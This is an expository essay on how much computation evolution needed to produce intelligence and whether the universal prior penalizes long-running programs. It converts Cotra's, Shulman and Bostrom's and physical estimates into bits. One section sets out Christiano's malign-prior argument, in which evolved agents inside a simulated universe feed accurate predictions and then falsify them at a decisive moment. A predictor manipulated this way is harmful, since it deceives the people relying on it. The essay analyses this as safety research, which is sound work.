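# How much computation evolution needed to produce intelligence, and why the universal prior does not charge for it

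## Program length, running time and the universal prior

The universal prior is a rule that assigns a probability to every finite string of zeros and ones before any evidence is seen. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a general method of prediction, and Leonid Levin gave it a rigorous form around 1970. A string is more probable if the computer programs that print it are shorter, regardless of how long they take to run.

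Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nerve cells to humans, and one well-known estimate puts the computation that animal nervous systems did in that time at about 10^41 elementary arithmetic operations. Yet a program that computes a whole universe from its laws until something in it evolves intelligence might be very short, and the universal prior would give it the same weight however long it ran. Some researchers conclude that beings inside such computed universes could influence the predictions of anyone who used the prior. To check that conclusion, one has to express both the computation evolution needed and the length of the program in bits.

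### A short program with a long run

The standard mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine. It has a tape of cells that each hold a symbol, usually 0 or 1, a head that sits over one cell, and a finite number of internal states. At each step the machine reads the cell under the head and then, following a fixed table, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right and goes into a new state. Some machines eventually halt, while others run forever.

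A program is a string of bits that tells a machine what to do. Its length is the number of bits in it, and its running time is the number of steps it takes before it has printed a given string. These can lie very far apart, as in this program in the language Python:

```
n = 0
while n < 10**41:
    n = n + 1
print(1)
```

The program is 46 characters long, counting spaces and line breaks, or 368 bits at eight bits per character. A computer that ran the loop a billion times a second would take about 3 × 10^24 years to reach the last line, more than 200 trillion times the age of the universe. Changing 41 to 99 multiplies the running time by 10^58 without making the program any longer.

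The loop is unnecessary because the last line alone gives the same output in 64 bits. A long run is useful in a short program only when the output depends on what happens during the run and nobody could write the result down directly in fewer bits.

Much smaller programs than this one can run for extremely long times. The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962, asks for the longest run among all Turing machines with a given number of states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) shows that the answer for five states and two symbols is 47,176,870 steps, using a computer-checked proof that covers 181,385,789 machines. For six states, the records listed in *BB(6)*, a wiki page of the online collaboration bbchallenge, include one from July 2000 of more than 5.36 × 10^42 steps. The record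 since June 2025 is larger than a tower of eleven million tens, each the exponent of the one below it.

Picking out one six-state machine takes about 58 bits. Its table has twelve entries, one for each pairing of a state with a symbol, and each entry is one of 28 instructions (two symbols to write, two directions to move, and seven places to go next, counting the halt). That gives 28^12, or 2.32 × 10^17, possible tables, which matches the number of machines given in *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026). Those 58 bits, plus the bits needed to describe the table's format, are enough for a run of more than 10^42 steps.

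### The reference machine and the prior

A program's length is meaningful only relative to a machine that runs it. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) uses the usual machine, which has a one-way read-only input tape, a one-way write-only output tape, and two-way work tapes. Because the output tape is one-way, the machine cannot change a bit after printing it. The machine need not halt. A program p prints a string x if the output begins with x and the machine has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x.

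A machine of this type is universal if it can imitate every other: give it a description of some machine followed by an input, and it prints what that machine would have printed. Infinitely many machines are universal. The reference machine is whichever of them one has picked for measuring lengths. The universal prior of a string x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, summing over all programs p that print x,

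where |p| is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight.

M(x) is the probability that the reference machine prints something that starts with x when its input tape is filled with coin flips, as Troiani and Murfet (2026) explain in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*. The tape begins with a given program p with probability 2^−|p|, and these probabilities add up because no program in the sum is the beginning of another.

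A program can also keep reading the tape while it runs and treat the flips as chance events, which suits a universe whose laws involve chance. Troiani and Murfet call such programs samplers. If the fixed part of the program has length v, and the random flips after it lead to x with probability q, those runs contribute q × 2^−v to M(x) in total. If a universe takes 100 bits to describe and its simulation prints x in one run out of a thousand, it contributes about as much as a 110-bit program that always prints x.

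The length of every program depends on the choice of reference machine. The essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a dialect of Python in which each letter or digit outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. A programmer can avoid making a whole program nearly ten times as long by using exec, a Python command that runs quoted text as code. Only the letters of exec need repeating, and ordinary Python goes between the quotation marks. Any Python program can therefore be written in the dialect with about 44 extra characters, or 352 bits, whatever its size.

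By the invariance theorem, the length of the shortest program for a string differs between any two universal machines by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator. But Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if one fixes a string and then chooses the machines, the ratio between the probabilities they give it can be anything. The claim that some universe "takes 128 bits" therefore has no definite meaning until the machine is specified. Comparisons between two programs on the same machine are more reliable, because the length of a translator that both need cancels out.

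Nobody can compute M exactly. Computing the sum would require knowing, for every program, whether it will ever print x, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether a program will eventually stop (Quanta Magazine, 2025). But any program found to print x gives a lower bound on M(x), because its weight is part of the sum. All estimates about universes that produce intelligence are lower bounds of this kind.

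### Predicting the next bit

To predict with the prior, one divides the probability of a longer string by the probability of the part already seen. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the data so far are 0101 and only three programs print them.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Steps to print five bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 3 bits | 8/64 | 01010101… | 10^41 |
| 10110 | 5 bits | 2/64 | 01011111… | 40 |
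| 011010 | 6 bits | 1/64 | 01010000… | 40 |

The weights add up to M(0101) = 11/64. Programs 110 and 011010 both print a 0 next, so M(01010) = 9/64. The next bit is therefore 0 with probability 9/11, or 82 percent, and 1 with probability 2/11. If it is 0, program 10110 is ruled out, and the probability that the sixth bit is 1 becomes 8/9.

The step counts in the last column of the table do not affect any of the other figures, which would be the same if program 110 needed forty steps instead of 10^41. The data eliminate programs but do not change the relative weights of those that remain. For example, 110 outweighs 011010 by eight to one both before and after the fifth bit. A program therefore has much influence on a prediction only if it is short compared with the other programs that print the same data, whatever its absolute length.

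If we add a fourth program, six bits long, that prints 0101 and then computes forever without printing anything else, M(0101) rises to 12/64 but neither continuation gains anything. The probabilities of 0 and 1 then add up to only 11/12. Sterkenburg explains that the sum falls short because a machine can stall on some inputs. Dividing each continuation's M value by the sum of the two, instead of by M(0101), restores the probabilities to 9/11 and 2/11.

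### Christiano's argument

In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, argued that a prior of this form would give very strange predictions. His argument concerns universe programs, which compute a large universe with simple laws, run it for a very long time and print some part of what happens there. Life with preferences probably appears somewhere in such a universe and, if conditions allow, spreads until it controls much of it. The program's output channel determines which events it prints and when it starts printing. In a universe made of a grid of cells, for example, it might print the state of one cell at regular intervals. The evolved agents, called consequentialists in the literature, may work out that their physics is simple, infer that programs like theirs have weight in somebody's universal prior, and guess which places in their universe are the most likely output channels.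 By controlling what happens in those places, they could first print accurate predictions of another world's data, which keeps the data from ruling out their program, and then falsify the predictions when someone in that world relies on them for an important decision.

The argument depends on the universe program being short. Christiano expected it to be, and thought that Turing machines with only two to four states could probably contain a universe hospitable to life. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* estimates the length for Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. It allots 6 bytes to the rule, 8 bytes to a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight box of cells, and 2 bytes to the output channel, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. The 6 bytes are based on real programs that people have competed to shorten. The starting pattern is a guess, with no demonstration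 that one so small would lead to life. The essay's own range is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

The argument so far ignores how long a program runs. Deciding whether running time should count requires first estimating how many operations evolution needed to produce intelligence, then converting that estimate into a penalty, the number of bits by which a given prior lowers a program's weight because of its running time. Whether the penalty matters depends on the other programs that print the same data. If they have to run just as long, they receive the same penalty, and the ratios between the programs' weights don't change.

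### From powers of ten to bits

Comparing estimates of computation with program weights requires converting powers of ten to powers of two. A run of N steps corresponds to log2(N) bits. Each factor of ten is about 3.32 bits, since 2^3.32 is about 10, so 10^41 steps correspond to 41 × 3.32, or about 136 bits. Multiplying the number of bits by 0.301 gives the exponent of ten.

| Factor | Bits |
|---|---|
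| 10 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 10^6 | 20 |
| 10^9 | 30 |
| 10^41 | 136 |

Probabilities convert to bits in the same way. In an example from Christiano, a civilization has a one in a thousand chance of adopting some strategy, so it takes 10 bits to single out the histories in which it does. Christiano also thought it plausible that evolved agents start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight among programs that do anything interesting, which is a handicap of at most 20 or 30 bits. Unlike the universal prior, a prior that divides each program's weight by its running time would add a much larger penalty of 136 bits. This would put evolved agents at a further disadvantage only if the rival programs avoided it.

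Because the penalty for running time is logarithmic, an estimate of evolution's computation that is wrong by a factor of a thousand changes the penalty by only 10 bits, little more than one character of program text. A mistake in converting operations to steps of the reference machine can matter much more. An operation, or FLOP, is one elementary arithmetic step, such as adding two numbers, and a Turing machine may need many of its own steps to carry it out. Filan and colleagues assume that their reference machine simulates other machines with at most polynomial overhead, which computer scientists ordinarily regard as mild. But if that overhead is quadratic, so that t steps on one machine become t² on another, a run of 10^41 steps becomes one of 10^82, and the penalty doubles from 136 bits to 272.

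## Estimating the operations performed by animal nervous systems

The two main estimates of how much computation evolution performed both come from attempts to forecast artificial intelligence. Each multiplies the number of animals alive at one time by the operations per second needed to simulate their nervous systems and by the time since such systems appeared. One counts mainly insects and the other counts worms. Once an arithmetic error in the insect estimate is corrected, their lowest results differ by only a factor of three.

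### Counting neurons

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked how much computing power engineers would need to repeat evolution's search for intelligence with a genetic algorithm. A genetic algorithm tests a population of candidate designs and makes varied copies of the ones that do best.

The estimate leaves out most of the history of life because engineers could skip it. Computers run on electricity, so there is no need to evolve the chemistry that gives cells energy. If the important discoveries are all in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant search began less than a billion years ago and involved far fewer organisms. About 10^19 insects are alive today, compared with 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and other single cells without a nucleus. Even at one operation per second per cell, simulating those cells would take at least 400,000 times the lowest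 rate that the paper's figures imply for all animal brains.

Testing the candidates is usually the most expensive part of a genetic algorithm. To find out how intelligent a simulated animal is, the program has to let its brain develop, learn and act. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted neurons instead of animals:

- They gave each of the 10^19 insects 10^5 neurons, the number in a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24. This is deliberately high. An ant has 250,000 neurons and a honeybee just under a million, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand.
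- They multiplied by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time.

The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much of its behavior the simulation reproduces. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the electric currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s. Models that divide the cell into many compartments need three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than that. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units could need two to three orders of magnitude less than the very simple one.

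| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP for 10^25 neurons over a billion years | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 | 138 to 141 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 | 148 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 4 × 10^47 | 158 |
| Many compartments | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 | 168 to 171 |

### From a rate to a total

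The totals in the table are the product of 10^25 neurons, the FLOP/s needed to simulate each one, and the 3.2 × 10^16 seconds in a billion years. Shulman and Bostrom instead calculate how fast a computer would have to be to simulate the billion years in one year, a billion times faster than real time. With the most detailed neuron models, at about 10^10 FLOP/s each, this takes 10^25 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 10^44 FLOP/s. With the simplest, at 1 FLOP/s each, it takes 10^25 × 1 × 10^9 = 10^34 FLOP/s.

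The range printed in the paper is 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end follows from the inputs, but the lower end is a thousand times too small. A total of 10^31 would mean that each neuron performs one operation every 17 minutes, far slower than in any model the paper lists. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude for the least computationally demanding model twice would produce this error, though this is only a guess.

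The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that even another century of hardware progress would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, supercomputers would take 100 years to reach the printed figure of 10^31 FLOP/s, which only just supports the conclusion, and about 120 years to reach the corrected figure of 10^34 FLOP/s.

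Multiplying the rate by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year again gives a total of 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP, the first and last totals in the table. A penalty for running time depends on the number of steps, so it must use the total rather than the rate. The total does not depend on the choice to finish in one year, since a computer a tenth as fast would take ten years and perform the same number of operations.

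Readers can easily mistake the rate for the total, and the paper's wording makes this more likely. It uses "FLOPS", which looks like a plural, to mean operations per second, and on the next page it describes the range as a number of computations that took place in the evolutionary past. Taking 10^34 as the total understates the computation by a factor of 32 million, or 25 bits.

### Counting worms

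Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached 10^41 by counting much smaller animals. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The estimate has three inputs:

- **Time.** Nearly all animals have neurons, so the first ones probably appeared around the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16.
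- **Population.** Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, are alive today. Cotra takes 10^21 as the average size of the ancestral population over the whole period.
- **Cost.** Each animal performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. The nematode *C. elegans* has around 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, so this allows slightly more than one operation per synapse per second.

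The animals together perform 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^25 FLOP/s, which over 10^16 seconds comes to 10^41 FLOP, or 136 bits. If the time were not rounded, the total would be 1.9 × 10^41 FLOP, or 137 bits.

The rate of 10^25 FLOP/s is exactly what the neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate would need at 1 FLOP/s each. The two totals differ only because their paper allows a billion years, about three times the rounded figure of 10^16 seconds. With the printed lower limit of 10^31, the insect estimate would start at 3 × 10^38 FLOP, and the worm estimate would appear to be well inside the insect range instead of just below it.

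The match is partly luck, because two differences between the estimates cancel. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23, a thirtieth of the 10^25 in the insect estimate, but each neuron is counted as about 33 FLOP/s instead of 1. Using the larger neuron count and the higher rate per neuron gives about 6 × 10^42 FLOP over 600 million years, or 142 bits.

### Small animals and uncertain inputs

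The calculation can ignore humans because they add very little to the total. Cotra puts a human brain at about 10^15 FLOP/s, as much as 100 billion worms, so seven billion people perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But the human population became that large only very recently. Before farming, according to Shulman and Bostrom, fewer than ten million people were alive at a time, and their brains would have performed less than 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' rate. Humans have also existed for only about 300,000 years. Ten million people living throughout that time would have performed roughly 10^35 operations, a millionth of the total.

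Including insects could raise the total number of operations fourfold, or by 2 bits. If an insect neuron performs as many operations as a worm neuron, 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each would perform about three times as many operations as the nematodes. With 3,000 neurons each, they would perform about a tenth as many.

Most of these worms and insects were not ancestors of humans. An engineer who knew in advance which lineages would lead to intelligence could leave out the others. Natural selection operated without foresight, and a universe program computes every lineage, including those that never lead to intelligence.

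Because each estimate is a product, a tenfold change in any input changes the total tenfold, which is 3.3 bits. The inputs differ greatly in how uncertain they are:

| Input | Value used | Alternative | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (Cotra) | 10^16 seconds | 1.9 × 10^16 seconds | +0.9 |
| Number of worms (Cotra) | 10^21 | 10^20 to 10^22 | −3.3 to +3.3 |
| Neurons per insect (Shulman and Bostrom) | 10^5 | 3,000 | −5 |
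| Cost per neuron (Shulman and Bostrom) | 1 FLOP/s | 1.2 × 10^10 FLOP/s | +33 |

Better data on populations and dates could change the estimate by at most about a dozen bits, while the level of detail in the neuron model can change it by 33. The right level of detail depends on how much of a neuron's behavior a simulation must reproduce before the simulated animal learns and acts like a real one, which nobody knows.

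### A ceiling on what engineers would need

Cotra wanted to know when somebody could afford to train a transformative model. To estimate how much computation the training would take, she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is based on the assumption that human methods of finding intelligence are about as efficient as natural selection, so engineers would need roughly as much computation as animal nervous systems have performed. The other five anchors gave much lower figures. The lowest, which started from the computation in one human brain up to the age of 32, had a median of about 10^28 FLOP after adjustments. The highest of the five, for a neural network that has to learn from tasks lasting months or years, had a median of about 10^38 FLOP.

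Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computation used in AI, notes in a 2022 summary that Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 percent. She thought it very likely that this much computation or less would be enough, since engineers could use smaller populations than nature did and measure success with less noise. She still centered the distribution at 10^41, partly to compensate for omissions such as the evolution of the cells that came before neurons. She also spread the estimate by about five orders of magnitude (17 bits), with more weight on smaller amounts.

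Shulman and Bostrom had similar reasons for treating their own range as conservative. Natural selection does not specifically favor intelligence, and often works against it, because large brains use energy and take longer to mature. Much of the selection occurs in contests between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but found no good basis for choosing among these numbers.

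The figure of 10^41 is a central estimate of the number of operations that nervous systems performed, and it could be too high or too low. As a figure for how much computation engineers would need, it is meant to be a generous upper bound, though it is often misread as a best guess. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* accepts the idea of an upper bound but argues that this one is too low because it omits the environment that the neurons respond to. For a program that reran the history of life on Earth, 10^41 is closer to a lower bound, since nervous systems would be only a small part of what the program had to compute.

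### How the forecast has fared

Cotra's model gave 2050 as the median date for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that dates in the 2050s are no longer plausible and attributes the error mainly to her estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training. She expected an improvement of about 30 percent a year, based mostly on one paper about image recognition, but the actual improvement was about 200 percent a year.

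These figures come from John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which had moved the median date to 2043. Including growth in spending and cheaper hardware, both versions projected that effective training computation would grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years. With the measured rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

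The forecast missed its date because of errors in how fast computing and algorithms were expected to improve. The evolution anchor had little influence on the forecast, so the miss is not evidence against 10^41 as a count of the operations nervous systems performed. Astral Codex Ten found that the dates barely change if the only anchor kept is the one for a network the size of a human brain that learns from tasks lasting hours to days. The same article gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times the figure in the original report. Using that number in a penalty for running time would mistakenly add about 13 bits.

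### Comparison with AI training runs

The largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The evolution anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, is 200 trillion times larger, a difference of about 47 bits. The gap has been shrinking. In 2022 Epoch AI found a difference of 17 orders of magnitude between the anchor and Google's PaLM, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The computation used in the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, which would require enormous increases in spending, a run would reach 10^41 FLOP about 20 years after Grok 4.

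Companies do not publish the size of every run, and some recent ones may be larger. But newer models do not always need more computation. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, citing a disclosure by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Commenting on the disclosure in *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that a run planned for January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Even that run would be nearly 14 orders of magnitude smaller than the evolution anchor.

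Models from training runs of roughly this scale already do difficult intellectual work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an organization that tests how long a task AI models can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Intelligence therefore requires less computation than evolution used. The human brain supports the same conclusion. By Cotra's figures, it performs about 10^24 operations between birth and age 32, so training Grok 4 took about as many operations as 500 brains perform by that age.

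Neither comparison includes everything that came before. A child starts with a genome that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. A language model learns from text that people wrote, using methods that people designed. The figure of 5 × 10^26 shows how little computation can produce intelligence when there are already intelligent beings to learn from, but not how much a search starting from nothing would need.

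A universe program has no such help unless someone writes it in, which makes the program longer. It also can't use a neuron model that takes little computation. If its laws are like ours, it has to compute the physics of all the matter in every neuron, as well as in the body and the surrounding world.

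## Adding the cost of computing the environment

Counts that include more than neurons run from roughly 10^50 operations for the chemistry of all life to 10^120 for the observable universe. These counts do not all measure the same thing. The number of operations a physical system performs can also differ greatly from the number of steps a program needs to simulate it.

### Sempere's objection and the reply

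In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that the evolution anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Whether a neuron fires depends on the stimuli that reach it, and those depend on the state of the world. A program that reruns evolution therefore has to keep track of the animals' surroundings, just as a program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network. Sempere thought the omission might amount to many orders of magnitude but did not know how many.

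*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) estimates the computation needed for two possible environments. A computer that can run Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so in 10^16 seconds it would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The hardware for one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere would perform 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both are negligible beside 10^41 FLOP, but neither is a fair comparison. One Minecraft computer, for example, serves only a handful of players, while the evolution anchor assumes 10^21 worms.

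An engineer could give the environment 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s and add only 40 percent to the 10^25 FLOP/s that the nervous systems take. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square meters, this gives each plot of ten meters by ten about 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s, more than the Minecraft computer. That may be plenty for terrain, weather and large animals. But each plot also contains about 200 million worms, which leaves at most 4,000 FLOP/s for each worm's surroundings. If each worm's surroundings needed 10^11 FLOP/s, the total would rise to 10^48 FLOP.

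People usually reply to Sempere that a simple artificial environment would be enough. Cotra thought running the model would probably take more computation than running its environment. Programs that played video games used about as much computation as the games, and better players would need larger networks while the games stayed the same. An engineer could also simulate a smaller planet and compute its empty regions in less detail.

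Nobody knows how simple the environment could be. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and gave up. Leaving out whatever human senses cannot detect would exclude microbes, which strongly influenced human evolution. A smaller world has fewer organisms and therefore fewer mutations, and conditions in any one region depend on what happens outside it. Still, engineers could experiment with the environment's detail and size, so the reply is a reasonable defense of 10^41 as a generous allowance for them.

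### Why a universe program computes everything

A universe program applies the same laws everywhere, with no engineer to simplify its world. To compute a desert more coarsely than the animals in it, the program would need extra code to identify the animals, decide how much detail to drop elsewhere and join the two regions. A thousand characters of such code would add 8,000 bits and divide the program's weight by 2^8000. Saving time does not increase a program's weight under the universal prior, so the programs with the most weight are likely to be those that compute everything in the same detail.

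Neurons also have no special status in natural selection. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay by the pseudonymous blogger Meandering Moose, points out that selection acts on DNA. What an animal learns during its life does not directly improve the genes it passes on. Its brain affects evolution only by helping it survive and reproduce, as its heart and digestive system do. There is therefore no reason to count only the brain's computation when estimating how much evolution used.

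A universe program can have different laws from ours. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, updating one cell takes only a few operations. But nobody knows how large the grid would have to be, or how long it would have to run, for intelligence to evolve in it. Calculations use the Earth because it is the only known example of a place where intelligence evolved.

### How many bits sunlight could erase

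One way to limit the computation on Earth without simulating anything is to start from its energy supply. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. Erasure turns two possible states into one, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much as the entropy of the memory falls. At 300 K, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

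The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, enough to erase 4 × 10^37 bits per second. Over a billion years, that comes to 1.3 × 10^54 bits. Heat from the planet's interior adds only about 5 × 10^13 watts, too little to change the result.

Living things stay well below this limit. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) gives the example of a cell adding an amino acid to a protein. Choosing one of 20 kinds takes 4.3 bits, which requires at least 1.24 × 10^−20 joules. Cells use 3.17 × 10^−19 joules, about 26 times the minimum.

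The limit is useful for testing other counts. The Earth's organisms contain about 5 × 10^37 DNA bases, and if cells read all of them at once, they could perform up to about 10^39 operations per second. Scharf and Witkowski calculate that this would take 10^20 watts, about a thousand times the power available from sunlight. Cells must therefore read only a tiny fraction of their DNA at any moment, and the corrected rate is at most 10^30 to 10^32 operations per second.

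Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, count every chemical bond that living things make or break as one operation. Photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts, and each bond takes between a few hundredths of an electron volt and three electron volts (one electron volt is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules). From these figures, they estimate 10^33 to 10^35 operations per second, or 10^50 to 10^52 over the four billion years of life on Earth. *Life's Energy and Information* cites an earlier estimate of 10^35 bits per second, the top of the per-second range, based on the assumption that life processes information at close to the minimum energy per bit.

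However, Landauer's principle limits only erasure, so a computation that never discards information could in theory avoid this limit. *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (Kurian, 2025) depends on this exception. It proposes that protein fibers inside cells compute by sharing single photons, which would allow all organisms with complex cells to perform about 10^41 operations per second and up to 10^60 in the Earth's history. If each operation erased a bit, those organisms would need more than 2,000 times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The experiments that Kurian cites show that the fibers share photons, but not that cells use this to compute. For ordinary animal neurons, Kurian's figure is about 10^25 operations per second, which is based on the total mass of animals but matches the rates from counting insects and worms.

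### Converting sunlight into FLOP

Erasing a bit is a much smaller task than performing a FLOP. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the researcher Ege Erdil made the conversion by starting from a very high limit and reducing it. Erdil took the Earth's energy supply as 4 × 10^24 joules a year and the temperature as 3 K, close to that of empty space, which allows about 10^47 erasures a year. The reductions were:

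- two orders of magnitude because the Earth's surface is at about 300 K;
- two to three because one FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures;
- four to five because real systems use far more energy than the Landauer minimum;
- two to three because most of the energy did nothing for evolution.

Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The total ranges from 10^43 FLOP using all the largest reductions to 10^46 using all the smallest.

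Ahuja and Schmidt replaced these guesses with the efficiency of the human body. They divided the energy a person uses per second by the FLOP/s of a human brain to get joules per FLOP, then applied that rate to the energy the Earth absorbed in a billion years. They assumed that the average joule of sunlight supported less information processing than a joule of human food, which would make the result an upper bound. Their estimate was 1.79 × 10^40 FLOP, a little below the evolution anchor. One of their tables lists 1.67 × 10^40 instead. Using only the brain's share of the body's energy gives 6.07 × 10^40.

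These figures are hard to reproduce from the description. A human body uses about 100 watts, and Cotra puts the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, so one FLOP takes 10^−13 joules. At that rate, a billion years of absorbed sunlight, or 4 × 10^33 joules, would support 4 × 10^46 FLOP, about two million times the published figure. Even the lowest brain estimate that Ahuja and Schmidt mention, 10^12 FLOP/s, gives 4 × 10^43 FLOP. Their calculation must include a further reduction, perhaps for sunlight that never reached a living thing. The inputs are in their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, and are worth checking before using the result.

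The close agreement with 10^41 would not resolve Sempere's objection even if the arithmetic were right. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy supply does not limit how much computation a simulation of the Earth would need.

### Counting atoms

Meandering Moose's essay directly estimates how much computation a simulation would need. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people and a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, which makes 10^44 atoms. At one operation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60 operations. The essay gives the total as 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt treat as a typing error.

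One operation per second is far too slow to follow chemistry. Atoms in a molecule can vibrate once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^−15 seconds), so programs that simulate molecules usually advance by about one femtosecond at a time. The Earth contains about 1.3 × 10^50 atoms, and four billion years is 1.3 × 10^32 femtoseconds. One operation per atom per femtosecond gives about 1.7 × 10^82 operations. This is about 22 orders of magnitude more than 10^60. The shorter time step accounts for 15 of them, the rest of the planet for six and the longer period for one.

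The result is a rough estimate. Most of the atoms are deep inside the planet, and counting only those in the oceans would lower the total by three orders of magnitude. But calculating the forces on each atom from its neighbors can take hundreds or thousands of operations at every step, which would raise it.

The count also leaves out the Sun, which most of this chemistry depends on. A program that began with the newly formed Earth would have to describe the planet and supply it with sunlight, which would make the program longer. The shortest program for a universe with our physics probably begins with the simple conditions of the early universe and computes everything that follows, including all the stars and planets where nothing evolves.

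### Lloyd's estimate for the observable universe

Lloyd (2002), in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated how many operations all the matter in the observable universe can have performed since the big bang. The calculation uses a theorem of quantum mechanics by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system needs a minimum time to change into a completely distinguishable state, as when a bit flips from 0 to 1, and this time is shorter if the system has more energy. The number of such changes per second is at most

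2E/πħ,

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds.

For E, Lloyd used the energy equivalent of all the matter within the distance light could have traveled since the big bang. If the universe has density ρ and age t, and c is the speed of light, that region has a volume of roughly (ct)³ and contains an energy of ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total:

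ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

With a density of 10^−27 kilograms per cubic meter and an age of 10^10 years, this comes to about 10^120 operations. Lloyd left out numerical factors such as 2π, and Kurian gives a range of 10^120 to 10^123 depending on which factors are included. The density falls as the universe expands, so the total grows with the square of the age instead of the fourth power. A universe in which intelligence took twice as long to appear would have performed about four times as many operations.

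Lloyd interprets the number both as the most computation that a computer made of all this matter could have done by now and as the least that a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly. The second interpretation is the important one for a universe program. Lloyd does not know how much extra computation simulating particle physics or gravity would take.

### Physical operations and simulation steps

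Simulating a system sometimes takes far fewer operations than the system itself performs. A falling stone may contain 10^25 atoms, but a few multiplications can predict where it will land. This works because the motions of individual atoms don't affect the answer and someone has found a formula that ignores them. No such formula is known for evolution, and a chemical change to a single DNA base can alter what happens to a whole lineage.

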